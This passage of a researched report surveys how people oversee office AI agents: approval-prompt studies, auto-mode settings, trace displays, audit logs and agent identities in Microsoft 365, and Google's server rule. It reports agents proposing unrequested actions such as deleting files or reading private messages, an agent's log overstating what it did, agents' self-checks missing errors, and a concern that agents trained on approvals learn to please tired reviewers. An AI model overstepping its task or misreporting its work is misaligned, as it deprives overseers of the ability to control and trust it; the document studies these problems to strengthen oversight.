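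*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on everyday tasks. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that handled email, a calendar and an airport trip. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

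One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and left the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, for people to approve or refuse. The table shows how often people approved those 7.

| Unrequested action | Asked about all 18 actions | Asked only about the 10 flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
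| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |

The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Plainer prompts, a shorter session and more familiar actions could all have helped. The second group blocked 54%, even though the model had picked out every action that deserved attention. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may have been too few to tire anyone.

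Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, so this group blocked only 40% overall. For private data, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without stopping any of the work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

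Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want a call to confirm a flight. None of the seven actions involved addressing a requested email to the wrong person, so the study doesn't measure how often people would notice that mistake.

### Auto mode in office apps

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Manual mode remains the default on Enterprise plans. The evidence in the announcement still came from Claude Code. *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the modes work in Anthropic's office agent, which can use email and other connected programs.

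In auto mode, the user's setting for each tool determines who reviews its actions:

| Setting for the tool | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Always allow | The action runs without a prompt or an automatic check, unless the connected program marks the tool as destructive |
| Needs approval | The automatic check reviews the action, and the user normally sees no prompt |
| Always ask | The user reviews the action, and the automatic check doesn't |
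| Blocked | The action can't run |

"Needs approval" is a misleading name in this mode, because the user's approval usually isn't needed. "Always allow" is riskier for email than it looks, because a correctly labelled tool for sending email isn't marked as destructive and would run with no review.

Anthropic suggests "Always ask" for a tool that sends email, and advises users to watch closely when an agent sends messages in their name. Vorwerck reports that the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

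Under the exception, the user's answer replaces the automatic check. A person is more likely to recognise the wrong customer, but the check may be better at detecting confidential data in an attachment. Running the check first and showing its result in the prompt would keep both safeguards. "Always ask" also covers only the tool the user selects. A user who applies it to outgoing email needs to apply it to calendar invitations too, since they can carry the same text to the same people.

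## Studies of people checking an agent's finished work

After an agent finishes, a person can review the result and the whole trace together instead of judging one action at a time. This review comes too late to stop an email from being sent, but it can still catch a wrong calendar entry or customer record before anyone relies on it. Whether people catch such errors depends on what they look at, and two groups of researchers tested this in 2026.

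### Redesigning the trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent browses the web, runs code and edits files. Magentic-UI lists the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with such agents.

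In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the agent had added only two.

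The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and stated the assumptions behind the answer. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. They also took longest with the specification. Each display was used for different tasks, so some of the difference could be due to errors that were easier to catch. The participants' comments are more informative than these counts, because people who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

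For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement and assumption to the supporting part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the old one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

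| Answer and judgement | Old display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the participant caught it | 13 (271 seconds, confidence 3.54) | 13 (230 seconds, confidence 4.23) |
| Wrong, but the participant approved it | 11 (252 seconds, confidence 3.64) | 11 (234 seconds, confidence 4.82) |
| Right, and the participant approved it | 22 (208 seconds, confidence 5.05) | 24 (211 seconds, confidence 4.71) |
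| Right, but the participant rejected it | 2 (151 seconds, confidence 1.50) | 0 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because two false alarms disappeared. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

Participants caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display, or 0.65 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so the true difference could be zero. The rise in confidence among people who approved a wrong answer was larger, at 0.85 standard deviations, and its interval (0.01 to 1.88) just excludes zero. The study had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could also have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays.

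With the old display, people felt less confident when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one, so their doubt gave some indication of an error. The most worrying result is that this difference disappeared with the redesign.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the ticks may be partly to blame. They wrote the ticks and notes by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants were therefore checking the agent's claims against a tidier display of those same claims.

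### Feeling sure, checking, and checking the right thing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. The interviewees checked the AI's work less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only afterwards, such as one who found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

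The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic tests. In the last two, it had a visible defect, meaning it failed the tests and included a comment explaining the problem. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

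The study separates three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how confident people felt and how thorough they thought they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running an example. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect.

Participants readily spotted the visible defects but fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

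Very few of the misses came from doing nothing, as the main path through the 71 tasks shows.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a gym member's charges and refunds, and its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example did not reveal the error. To expose it, someone had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should total zero.

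How thorough people felt was a slightly better guide to whether they had caught the defect than how confident they felt. The same person tended to report being more thorough on the task where they caught the defect than on the one where they missed it. They also spent longer on it, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

Skill in the underlying work helped too. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in an office, a sales representative who knows the customers would check an agent's work better than a colleague who only has more experience with agents.

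Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better, and some had also begun to expect traps.

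The planted defects were small and varied in difficulty, from 8% fixed in one task to 75% in another, so 39% isn't a general detection rate. The pattern does match accounts from 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Some of them treated passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. Office work rarely has even tests to catch errors such as an edit to the wrong company's record.

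### The case that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that results like these follow from how companies design agents. An agent shows its reasoning, the tools it called and the inputs it passed to them, but a person checking the work needs to see the few decisions that could be wrong and have a way to judge them independently. They have to do this while also pursuing their own goal, granting permissions and foreseeing consequences, at a pace the agent sets.

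They connect this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare cases that need a person. They also worry that developers who treat a user's approval as evidence of good work may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

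The two experiments support the first part of this argument well. Participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and a tidier account of that process made them more confident but no more accurate. The experiments provide little evidence about the claimed decline in skill, because the display studies lasted an hour per person and the programmers improved between rounds. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it directly.

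They accept only in part that better tools will solve the problem. They argue that an explanation helps only if the reader is paying attention, that it can be wrong, and that it can sway readers before they have formed their own opinion. They add that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and give the checking to people who don't gain from approval.

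### Better displays, approved plans and flagged assumptions

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people review office tasks that an agent had finished. The tasks involved CVs, news articles, book lists and customer reviews, with results in Google Sheets or Slack. In some sessions, participants saw the chat, a list of progress steps and the output. In others, they could also open a diagram in which each box was an operation and each line showed data passing from one operation to the next. Every task contained an error, and participants had to judge whether the agent had completed it successfully.

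| Error | Correct judgements with chat only | Correct judgements with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the articles meant for Slack and for the spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a third sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
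| Total | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

This is a far bigger gain than the redesigned Magentic-UI display produced. That may be because the diagram showed a missing or misdirected step as a missing or misdirected line, while the ticks in the other study only repeated the agent's own account of what it had done. A participant looking at the diagram could see two branches where the task required three. The diagram hardly helped with the fictional place, where the steps were correct and the mistake was in one fact.

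How people used the diagram mattered as much as having it. Participants who looked only at the output judged 1 of 10 jobs correctly, and the two who looked only at the diagram both got it wrong. Those who compared sources, such as the prompt against the spreadsheet, succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions, though they may simply have been more careful people.

The study's design probably makes the diagram look more helpful than it is. No job was correct, so a participant who became suspicious of everything would have scored 100%, and the study could not count false alarms. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) has a related limitation. It found that people answered questions about coding agents' traces faster and more accurately with a visual display than with raw logs, but the questions were multiple choice, and anyone asked where an error is already knows that there is one.

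*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested advance approval of an agent's plans with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking. Three of the plans were flawed, and between 79% and 97% of the people who could not edit plans trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit didn't make their trust more accurate, and the average quality of the plans fell slightly because some people made correct plans worse.

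The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a current one would write better plans. But the finding is more about the people reading the plans than about the model, and the flaws in a better plan are probably harder to spot. An agent can also carry out a correct plan badly. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing each step as it ran raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%. Similarly, an agent with the correct plan "Look up the customer, then reply" can still open the wrong customer's record.

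That result supports having people take part while the agent works, as Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) also recommend in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Their spreadsheet agent pauses whenever it changes data or formulas. They report that, in a comparison with an ordinary agent, the 16 participants caught errors that a review afterwards would have missed and felt that they shared ownership of the result.

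The third proposal is that agents flag their own assumptions. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked this, and three of them disagreed with an assumption that they would otherwise have had to find in the trace, but participants did not catch more errors overall. An agent can list only the assumptions it recognises as such, so one that mistakes a fictional town for a European one would not flag the mistake.

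Agents are also poor judges of their own results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks and found that the agents' checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results, so a passed check is weak evidence that the work is correct. When a check did report an error, it was right about 93% of the time, which makes reported errors worth investigating.

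*MUSE* (2026) is a study of a system that warns users about likely mistakes in data analysis. People tended to act on warnings that came with a ready fix, and more often left unaddressed the ones that required knowledge of the subject. Deciding whether two similar company names belong to the same customer also requires that kind of knowledge.

### A one-screen summary for the sales enquiry

Suppose the sales enquiry came from Dana Reyes at Marlow Packaging, but the agent opened the record of a different company, Marlow Packing. A summary based on these findings might look like the one below. The software holds back the invitation, the team post and the reply until the representative has read the summary.

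| Part of the summary | What the representative sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Reply and invitation to Dana Reyes, outside the company; team post to the sales channel, 14 readers | Drafts and channel membership |
| Customer match | Enquiry from Marlow Packaging, record of Marlow Packing: **no match** | Sender's address compared with the record |
| Changed fields | Status: "dormant" to "call arranged". Next call: blank to Thursday 10:00 | Old and new values in the customer database |
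| Assumptions | Standard price list, because the enquiry gave no quantity | The agent's own account |
| Irreversible actions | Invitation, team post and reply, all waiting | Held tool calls |

The second row is the most important. In the study of office tasks, people succeeded mainly when they compared sources, so the software should compare them and show both names side by side. A plain list of the eight tool calls would show "Look up the customer record: done", which is true but useless. The comparison can be inconclusive, for example if Reyes writes from a personal address. The summary should then show "could not check", because a tick would give people false confidence, as the redesigned display did.

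Most of the rows come from the programs rather than the agent because of errors like the shopping-cart one, where the log had three items and the cart had two. Only the agent can supply the list of assumptions, so the summary labels it as the agent's account. Each row should also link to the part of the trace behind it, since participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted an overview they could expand.

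The summary treats the agent's actions as one batch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because related actions are easier to judge together. The record and the reply would each look fine in separate prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking people to record their own decision before they see the agent's. Here, the representative could pick the customer from a short list before seeing the agent's choice. This takes a few seconds, so it makes most sense when the database holds several similar names.

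No published study has tested a summary like this on email and customer records, but a firm could test its own. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. The firm could put a wrong recipient in a few held drafts, make sure the software can never send them, and count how many the representatives reject. It should also count the good drafts they reject, because otherwise reviewers who are too suspicious would appear to perform best. Showing people the errors they missed may improve their checking, as it seemed to for the programmers. But managers could also use the results to rank staff by their mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

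## Microsoft 365: agent identities and audit records

A summary like the one for the sales enquiry can only be as accurate as the records it draws on. Joining the records should be easier in Microsoft 365 than in most offices, because Microsoft runs the mailbox, the calendar, the messaging program Teams and several of the agents that use them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent acts through the account of the person it works for, while its Scout agent has its own identity.

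### Copilot Cowork asks before some actions

Copilot Cowork sends email, books meetings and posts in Teams for a user. It is a separate product from Anthropic's Cowork, although it runs partly on Anthropic's models. Nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies use it, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

Microsoft's detailed instructions for Copilot Cowork, published during the preview, describe approval prompts only before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting in Teams. The promise in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) that "You approve each action before it happens" is therefore too broad. The prompt shows the draft and its recipients. The user can approve the action once, approve all pending actions, or choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. If the user refuses, Cowork skips that action and continues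 with the rest of the job.

*Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) describes how approvals worked in November. If a user chose "Don't ask again" for email or Teams, that choice ended with the conversation. Cowork can also use connectors, which link it to other companies' programs. A user can choose "Always allow" for a connector's tool, and that permission carries over to later conversations unless the connector's publisher changes the tool.

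In the sales enquiry example, Cowork would therefore normally ask before sending the reply, but it might edit the customer record without asking. The agent's mistake was choosing the wrong record, and a permanent approval would allow that edit without anyone checking it first.

Cowork can also start work on a schedule or when a message arrives. These tasks run with their creator's permissions and need approval before changing a shared system, unless the creator approved the change in advance. Heil found no setting that lets an administrator force approval or turn off "Always allow". A new setting closes part of this gap by letting administrators choose "Allow", "Require approval" or "Restrict" for email to people outside the company, according to KBY Technologies' *MC1583195* (2026). Under the default, "Allow", the user must still confirm each external email. Microsoft plans to make the setting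 generally available in mid-December 2026.

### Scout works in the background

Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout in June as an agent that stays active and acts without a new request each time. It runs on OpenClaw, the software used by Yue and in *Agents of Chaos*, with Microsoft's own identity and access controls added. Scout is available only in the Frontier preview programme. Microsoft warns in its access instructions that Scout can send data to services outside Microsoft 365, so administrators have to opt in separately.

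Scout runs some actions automatically, asks the user before running others and blocks the rest. When it asks, the user can choose "Always allow" for similar actions. According to Microsoft's introductory guide, automatic approval must be switched on separately for each capability.

Like the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, Scout has a "heartbeat" mode that starts it at regular intervals of 15 minutes to two hours. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so by default Scout skips any action that would need one. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, heartbeat permissions are separate from those for ordinary sessions, and messages sent in this mode contain only generic content. These defaults are sensible, but users can change them.

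| | Copilot Cowork | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | General, for work accounts | Preview only |
| Identity | The user's account | Its own |
| What starts it | A request, a schedule or an incoming message | The same, and regular background checks |
| Approval | Asks before sensitive actions | Depends on the action's level |
| Longest-lasting approval | "Always allow" for a connector's tool | "Always allow" for similar actions |
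| If nobody is there to approve | Runs only changes approved in advance | Skips the action in heartbeat mode |

A newer agent, Autopilot, works in the cloud and also has its own identity. It began rolling out to preview customers on 17 November (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). Administrators decide whether it can act without approval, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). It isn't clear whether Autopilot will replace Scout.

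### The attribution problem

Cowork takes every action through the user's Microsoft 365 account, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. As with other delegated access, a log that records only the account can't show whether the user or the agent sent an email.

Microsoft's log of Copilot activity contains more detail. According to Microsoft's documentation, it has separate columns for the person, the agent and the name of the AI model. Another field lists the files and emails involved and shows whether each was read, created or modified, according to VisualSP, a software vendor. Microsoft's list of typical Cowork events includes new conversations, scheduled prompts, browser tasks, uploads and new files, but not individual emails sent. An investigator may still have to match an entry in this log with one in the mail log.

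Microsoft describes the "AgentId" column as the agent's version number, while the independent *Agent Audit Event Taxonomy Reference* describes it as a unique identifier for the agent. A firm should check a few of its own records before relying on that column.

A separate identity puts the agent's name in the log. It also lets administrators or a security team restrict the agent, for example if it misbehaves, without changing the user's access. Microsoft explains that many powerful permissions were designed for a careful human administrator, and that an agent with the same permissions could quickly delete users or change security settings. Some agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, have a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart, according to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026).

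The agent's name doesn't show who asked for the work, though. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* recommends that each agent identity have a human sponsor who is responsible for its access. If the sponsor leaves the company, the role passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But the sponsor may know nothing about a particular job, because anyone in a Teams conversation might mention Autopilot and ask it to book a meeting.

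The log therefore has to name both the agent and the person who delegated the task, as South proposes. Three versions of an invented entry show the difference. In each, a representative called Kim Osei has asked an agent to answer the sales enquiry.

| Arrangement | Entry in the mail log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses Osei's access | Kim Osei replied to Dana Reyes | Whether Osei or the agent sent it |
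| Agent has its own identity | Sales agent replied to Dana Reyes | Who asked for the reply |
| Own identity and a record of delegation | Sales agent replied to Dana Reyes for Kim Osei, task 4821 | Why the agent wrote what it did |

Microsoft promises that Scout's work will be attributable to a known actor in the company's directory, but users sign in to Scout with their own work credentials. A firm that tries the preview should therefore have Scout send a test email and check whose name appears in each log.

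### Agent 365

Agent 365 is Microsoft's register of AI agents, with tools for monitoring them. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since it launched in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those agents do regular work.

For each agent, the register lists what it is, where it was built, who owns it and which tools it uses. It also covers agents from other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. For some platforms, the register also shows what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded. Microsoft is giving these outside agents identities in its directory and expects to finish in December.

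A person's role determines how much agent activity they can see. Administrators can monitor every agent in Agent 365 through the security program Microsoft Defender. An agent's manager can see all of its sessions, while other users can see only their own interactions with it. When a firm creates an agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform, a developer builds it, an administrator approves it, and a manager "hires" it and oversees its work (Microsoft, 2026).

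A session record in the Teams activity tab contains the fields below, according to Microsoft's instructions for managers. The right-hand column applies them to the sales enquiry.

| Field | In the sales enquiry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Reyes's email, or Osei's request |
| Actions | The tool calls, with the final one marked |
| Thought process (optional) | The agent's explanation for its choices |
| Title and AI-generated summary | "Replied to enquiry and arranged call" |
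| Status | Running, completed or failed |
| Channel and start time | Outlook, 10:02 |

A manager could easily misread some of these fields. The status "Completed" shows only that the session ended normally, which can happen even when the agent updates the wrong customer's record. The summary comes from a model, so it may repeat the agent's mistake in more fluent language. If a trigger or an action is missing, Microsoft tells managers to ask the developer whether the agent logs it correctly, so the completeness of the record depends on the developer.

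Sessions also don't always match jobs. In Outlook, everything in one email thread belongs to one session, so a second request from Reyes in the same thread a month later would be in the same session as the first. In Teams, a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. If Osei took 40 minutes to answer the agent's question, the end of the job could appear in a second session.

The listed fields don't include the name of the person who approved an action. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, would require it. Their minimum set has four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state, its activity, its decisions and requests for help, and its exchanges with people. Their example log, from an email agent, shows when the agent finished a draft, which rule then required approval, and that the reviewer asked for a different event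 date. They have not tested whether such records help investigators, but without records of the agent's decisions, requests for help and exchanges with people, nobody could tell whether a mistake had been approved.

### Traces and spans

Most jobs cross several programs, so the programs need a common way to label their records. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, provides one. It represents each operation as a span, with a name, a start and end time, a result, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that caused it (its parent). All the spans in one job share a trace identifier, a random number long enough that two jobs will almost never have the same one.

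Monitoring software can use these identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree. The user's request is at the top and has no parent. The tool calls are its children, and any operation a tool call starts is a child of that call. The order doesn't depend on the programs' clocks, which may differ by a few seconds.

Parents matter more when an agent does several things at once. The preview version of Cowork can split a complex task among subagents that work in parallel. A list sorted by time would mix their actions together, but the tree would show which subagent took each action.

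The basic structure of traces and spans has been stable since 2021, but the vocabulary for agents is newer. OpenTelemetry has separate names for a span that covers an agent's run and one that covers a single tool call, though in late 2025 it still marked these conventions as under development. Two monitoring programs could therefore name the same step differently, so a firm should check which version of the conventions each of its programs follows.

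Engineers mainly use traces to find slow or broken software, and they often store only a sample to save money. An investigator needs the trace for one particular email, so a firm that uses traces for oversight has to keep all of them, at least for jobs that change something.

### Reconstructing the sales enquiry

Suppose Osei's firm finds a wrong entry in its customer database. An investigator collects the logs from the four programs, selects Osei's user name and sorts the log entries by time. The log entries are invented for this example, in which the agent used Osei's access.

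| Time | Log | Entry under Osei's name |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:01 | Mail | Searched for "enquiry" |
| 10:02:04 | Mail | Read thread from Dana Reyes, Marlow Packaging |
| 10:02:09 | Customer records | Opened Marlow Packing |
| 10:02:12 | Customer records | Opened Marlow Packaging |
| 10:02:15 | Calendar | Viewed Thursday |
| 10:02:21 | Calendar | Created "Call with Dana Reyes", Thursday 10:00 |
| 10:02:26 | Customer records | Changed Marlow Packing from "dormant" to "call arranged" |
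| 10:02:30 | Messaging | Posted "Call arranged with Marlow" to the sales channel |
| 10:02:58 | Mail | Sent reply to Dana Reyes |

Two explanations fit these entries equally well. The agent may have opened Marlow Packing's record by mistake and changed its status, while Osei opened the correct record herself to look something up. Or the agent may have opened the correct record and failed to update it, while Osei, who had just arranged a call with Marlow Packing over the phone, updated Marlow Packing's record herself.

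If the first account is true, the investigator should change Marlow Packing back to "dormant", but if the second is true, that change would overwrite a correct entry.

Now suppose the agent has its own identity and every program stores the trace identifier. The investigator searches for the identifier attached to the reply and gets the tree below.

| Span | Parent | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
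| Request | None | Kim Osei | "Answer this sales enquiry, arrange a call and record it" |
| 1 | Request | Sales agent | Searched mail |
| 2 | Request | Sales agent | Read thread from Dana Reyes, Marlow Packaging |
| 3 | Request | Sales agent | Opened Marlow Packing |
| 4 | Request | Sales agent | Viewed Thursday |
| 5 | Request | Sales agent | Created the call with Dana Reyes |
| 6 | Request | Sales agent | Changed Marlow Packing to "call arranged" |
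| 7 | Request | Sales agent | Posted to the sales channel |
| 8 | Request | Sales agent | Sent reply to Dana Reyes |
| 8a | 8 | Kim Osei | Approved the reply |

The first account was right. The agent opened and changed Marlow Packing, and the entry for Marlow Packaging at 10:02:12 is missing from the tree because Osei opened that record herself. Span 8a also shows that she approved the reply. Span 6 has no approval under it, so she had no chance to stop the edit.

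In this case, recording the agent's identity in the log would have been enough to show whether the agent or the person edited Marlow Packing. If the agent had been working on two enquiries at once, both sets of entries would carry its name, and a trace identifier would be needed to tell the two jobs apart.

### What the records miss

In this example, the customer database is most likely to drop the trace identifier, because another company may run it. The agent's program should still have a copy of the requests it sent, so the investigator could match them to the database's entries by record number and time. This would usually work, unless Osei had edited the same record in the same minute.

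Some outside services now send their records to Microsoft. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, streams its agents' activity into Agent 365, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* (2026). Google instead requires agents to connect to its office programs through its servers.

Even a complete tree doesn't show why the agent chose Marlow Packing. The optional "thought process" field might help, but it contains the agent's own account, and Ash's reports in *Agents of Chaos* show that such accounts can be unreliable. The search results that the agent received would be better evidence, because they would show whether the search missed the other company or the agent picked the wrong one of the two.

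Unregistered agents are harder to detect. If an employee runs an agent on a laptop and signs in as herself, its actions appear as ordinary entries under her name, and an investigator may not know there is an agent to look for. In November, Microsoft announced tools that search employees' computers for such agents. Registration gives no protection against them, and the count of 50 million registered agents can't be used to estimate how many are unregistered.

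The logs can also miss changes to the controls. Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, blocked several agents and then searched Microsoft's audit log for the blocks. The log included some of them, but none of Microsoft's prebuilt agents or agents in SharePoint, its file-sharing program. Without those records, an investigator could see that an agent stopped working but not who blocked it. The test dates from February, before Agent 365 launched in May, so Microsoft may have closed the gap.

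Heil notes that when an administrator blocks a Cowork plugin, which can include connectors to other programs, conversations already under way can continue to use it until they finish. Log entries showing the plugin in use after the block may therefore be genuine rather than errors.

### The cost to privacy

Detailed logs help investigators but also let an employer read much of what its staff write. Microsoft stores Cowork prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. Investigators with the right access can search the full text of conversations, along with uploaded files and the instructions for scheduled tasks. An employee might ask an agent to reschedule a meeting around a medical appointment, and that request would be in the company's records.

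Microsoft replaces user names with pseudonyms in some of its compliance tools and restricts access by role. Pseudonyms give weak protection when the log includes the message text, because anyone on the sales team could tell who wrote a message about the Thursday call with Dana Reyes.

A firm that collects logs to investigate accidents could also end up using them to judge how employees spend their time. In preview organisations, Microsoft is turning on by default a feature that sorts people's work in Cowork into categories, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* (2026). Employees who expect to be judged this way may take sensitive work to an unregistered agent, which would leave the firm with worse records.

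Customers have even less say. Reyes wrote to a sales representative and probably did not expect an agent's log to hold a second copy of her email. That copy may remain even if the firm later deletes the email from the mailbox.

Firms can reduce these costs by logging less text. The reconstruction above needed names, times, identifiers and the old and new values in the customer record, but not the text of the enquiry or the reply. The log could hold a reference to each email so that an investigator could open the original if necessary. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents make recording the text of prompts and answers optional.

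Sometimes an investigator needs the text. If a malicious email misled the agent, the email's exact words are the main evidence, and a reference to the email can't recover them once someone has deleted the original. A firm could keep the text for a few weeks under tighter access rules and keep the identifiers and changed values for longer, if any legal duty to keep logs allows this.

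## Google Workspace: requiring agents to use Google's own servers

Microsoft's approach to oversight relies on identities and records. Google is also restricting how agents reach its office programs. Under terms published on 24 November 2026, software driven by an AI agent must use Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool to reach Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the rest of Google Workspace from 1 February 2027. This gives Google one place to limit an agent's tools, ask for confirmation and log calls, and lets it decide whose agents can send email through Gmail.

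### The rule and its dates

Many agents have so far used REST APIs, the same interfaces that ordinary applications use to read and change Workspace data. The new rule is in the Workspace AI Tools Addendum to Google's developer terms. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the rule's main sentence, which requires AI agents, and any tool that an agent, a harness or an AI model controls, to use a Google MCP server. That sentence doesn't mention the command-line tool, but KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* (2026) reports that Google will accept either the tool or an MCP server.

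The definitions cover any "connector, proxy, command line interface, or third-party service", so a developer can't avoid the rule by putting another program between the agent and Gmail. Smith thinks they plausibly cover a personal script that feeds someone's inbox to a language model. The rule doesn't affect software that doesn't involve AI, such as a fixed script that copies contacts into a customer database. If a firm added a model to that script just to sort the contacts, the rule would probably apply, even though the script still determined every step.

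The Addendum also forbids developers to disguise an agent. If a developer breaks either rule, Google can restrict or remove the tool's access or suspend the developer's account. According to Faisal (2026) and Smith, agents' direct requests will still work, but Google will hold them to its lowest usage tier whatever plan the developer has. Faisal's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* therefore overstates the change when it describes direct access as "being shut off" for agents.

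| Date | Rule or change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2026 | Developers may request only the permissions they need, and must screen agents' prompts and responses for attacks | In force |
| 24 November 2026 | MCP servers and command-line tool generally available, with two usage tiers | In force |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use one of those two routes | Announced |
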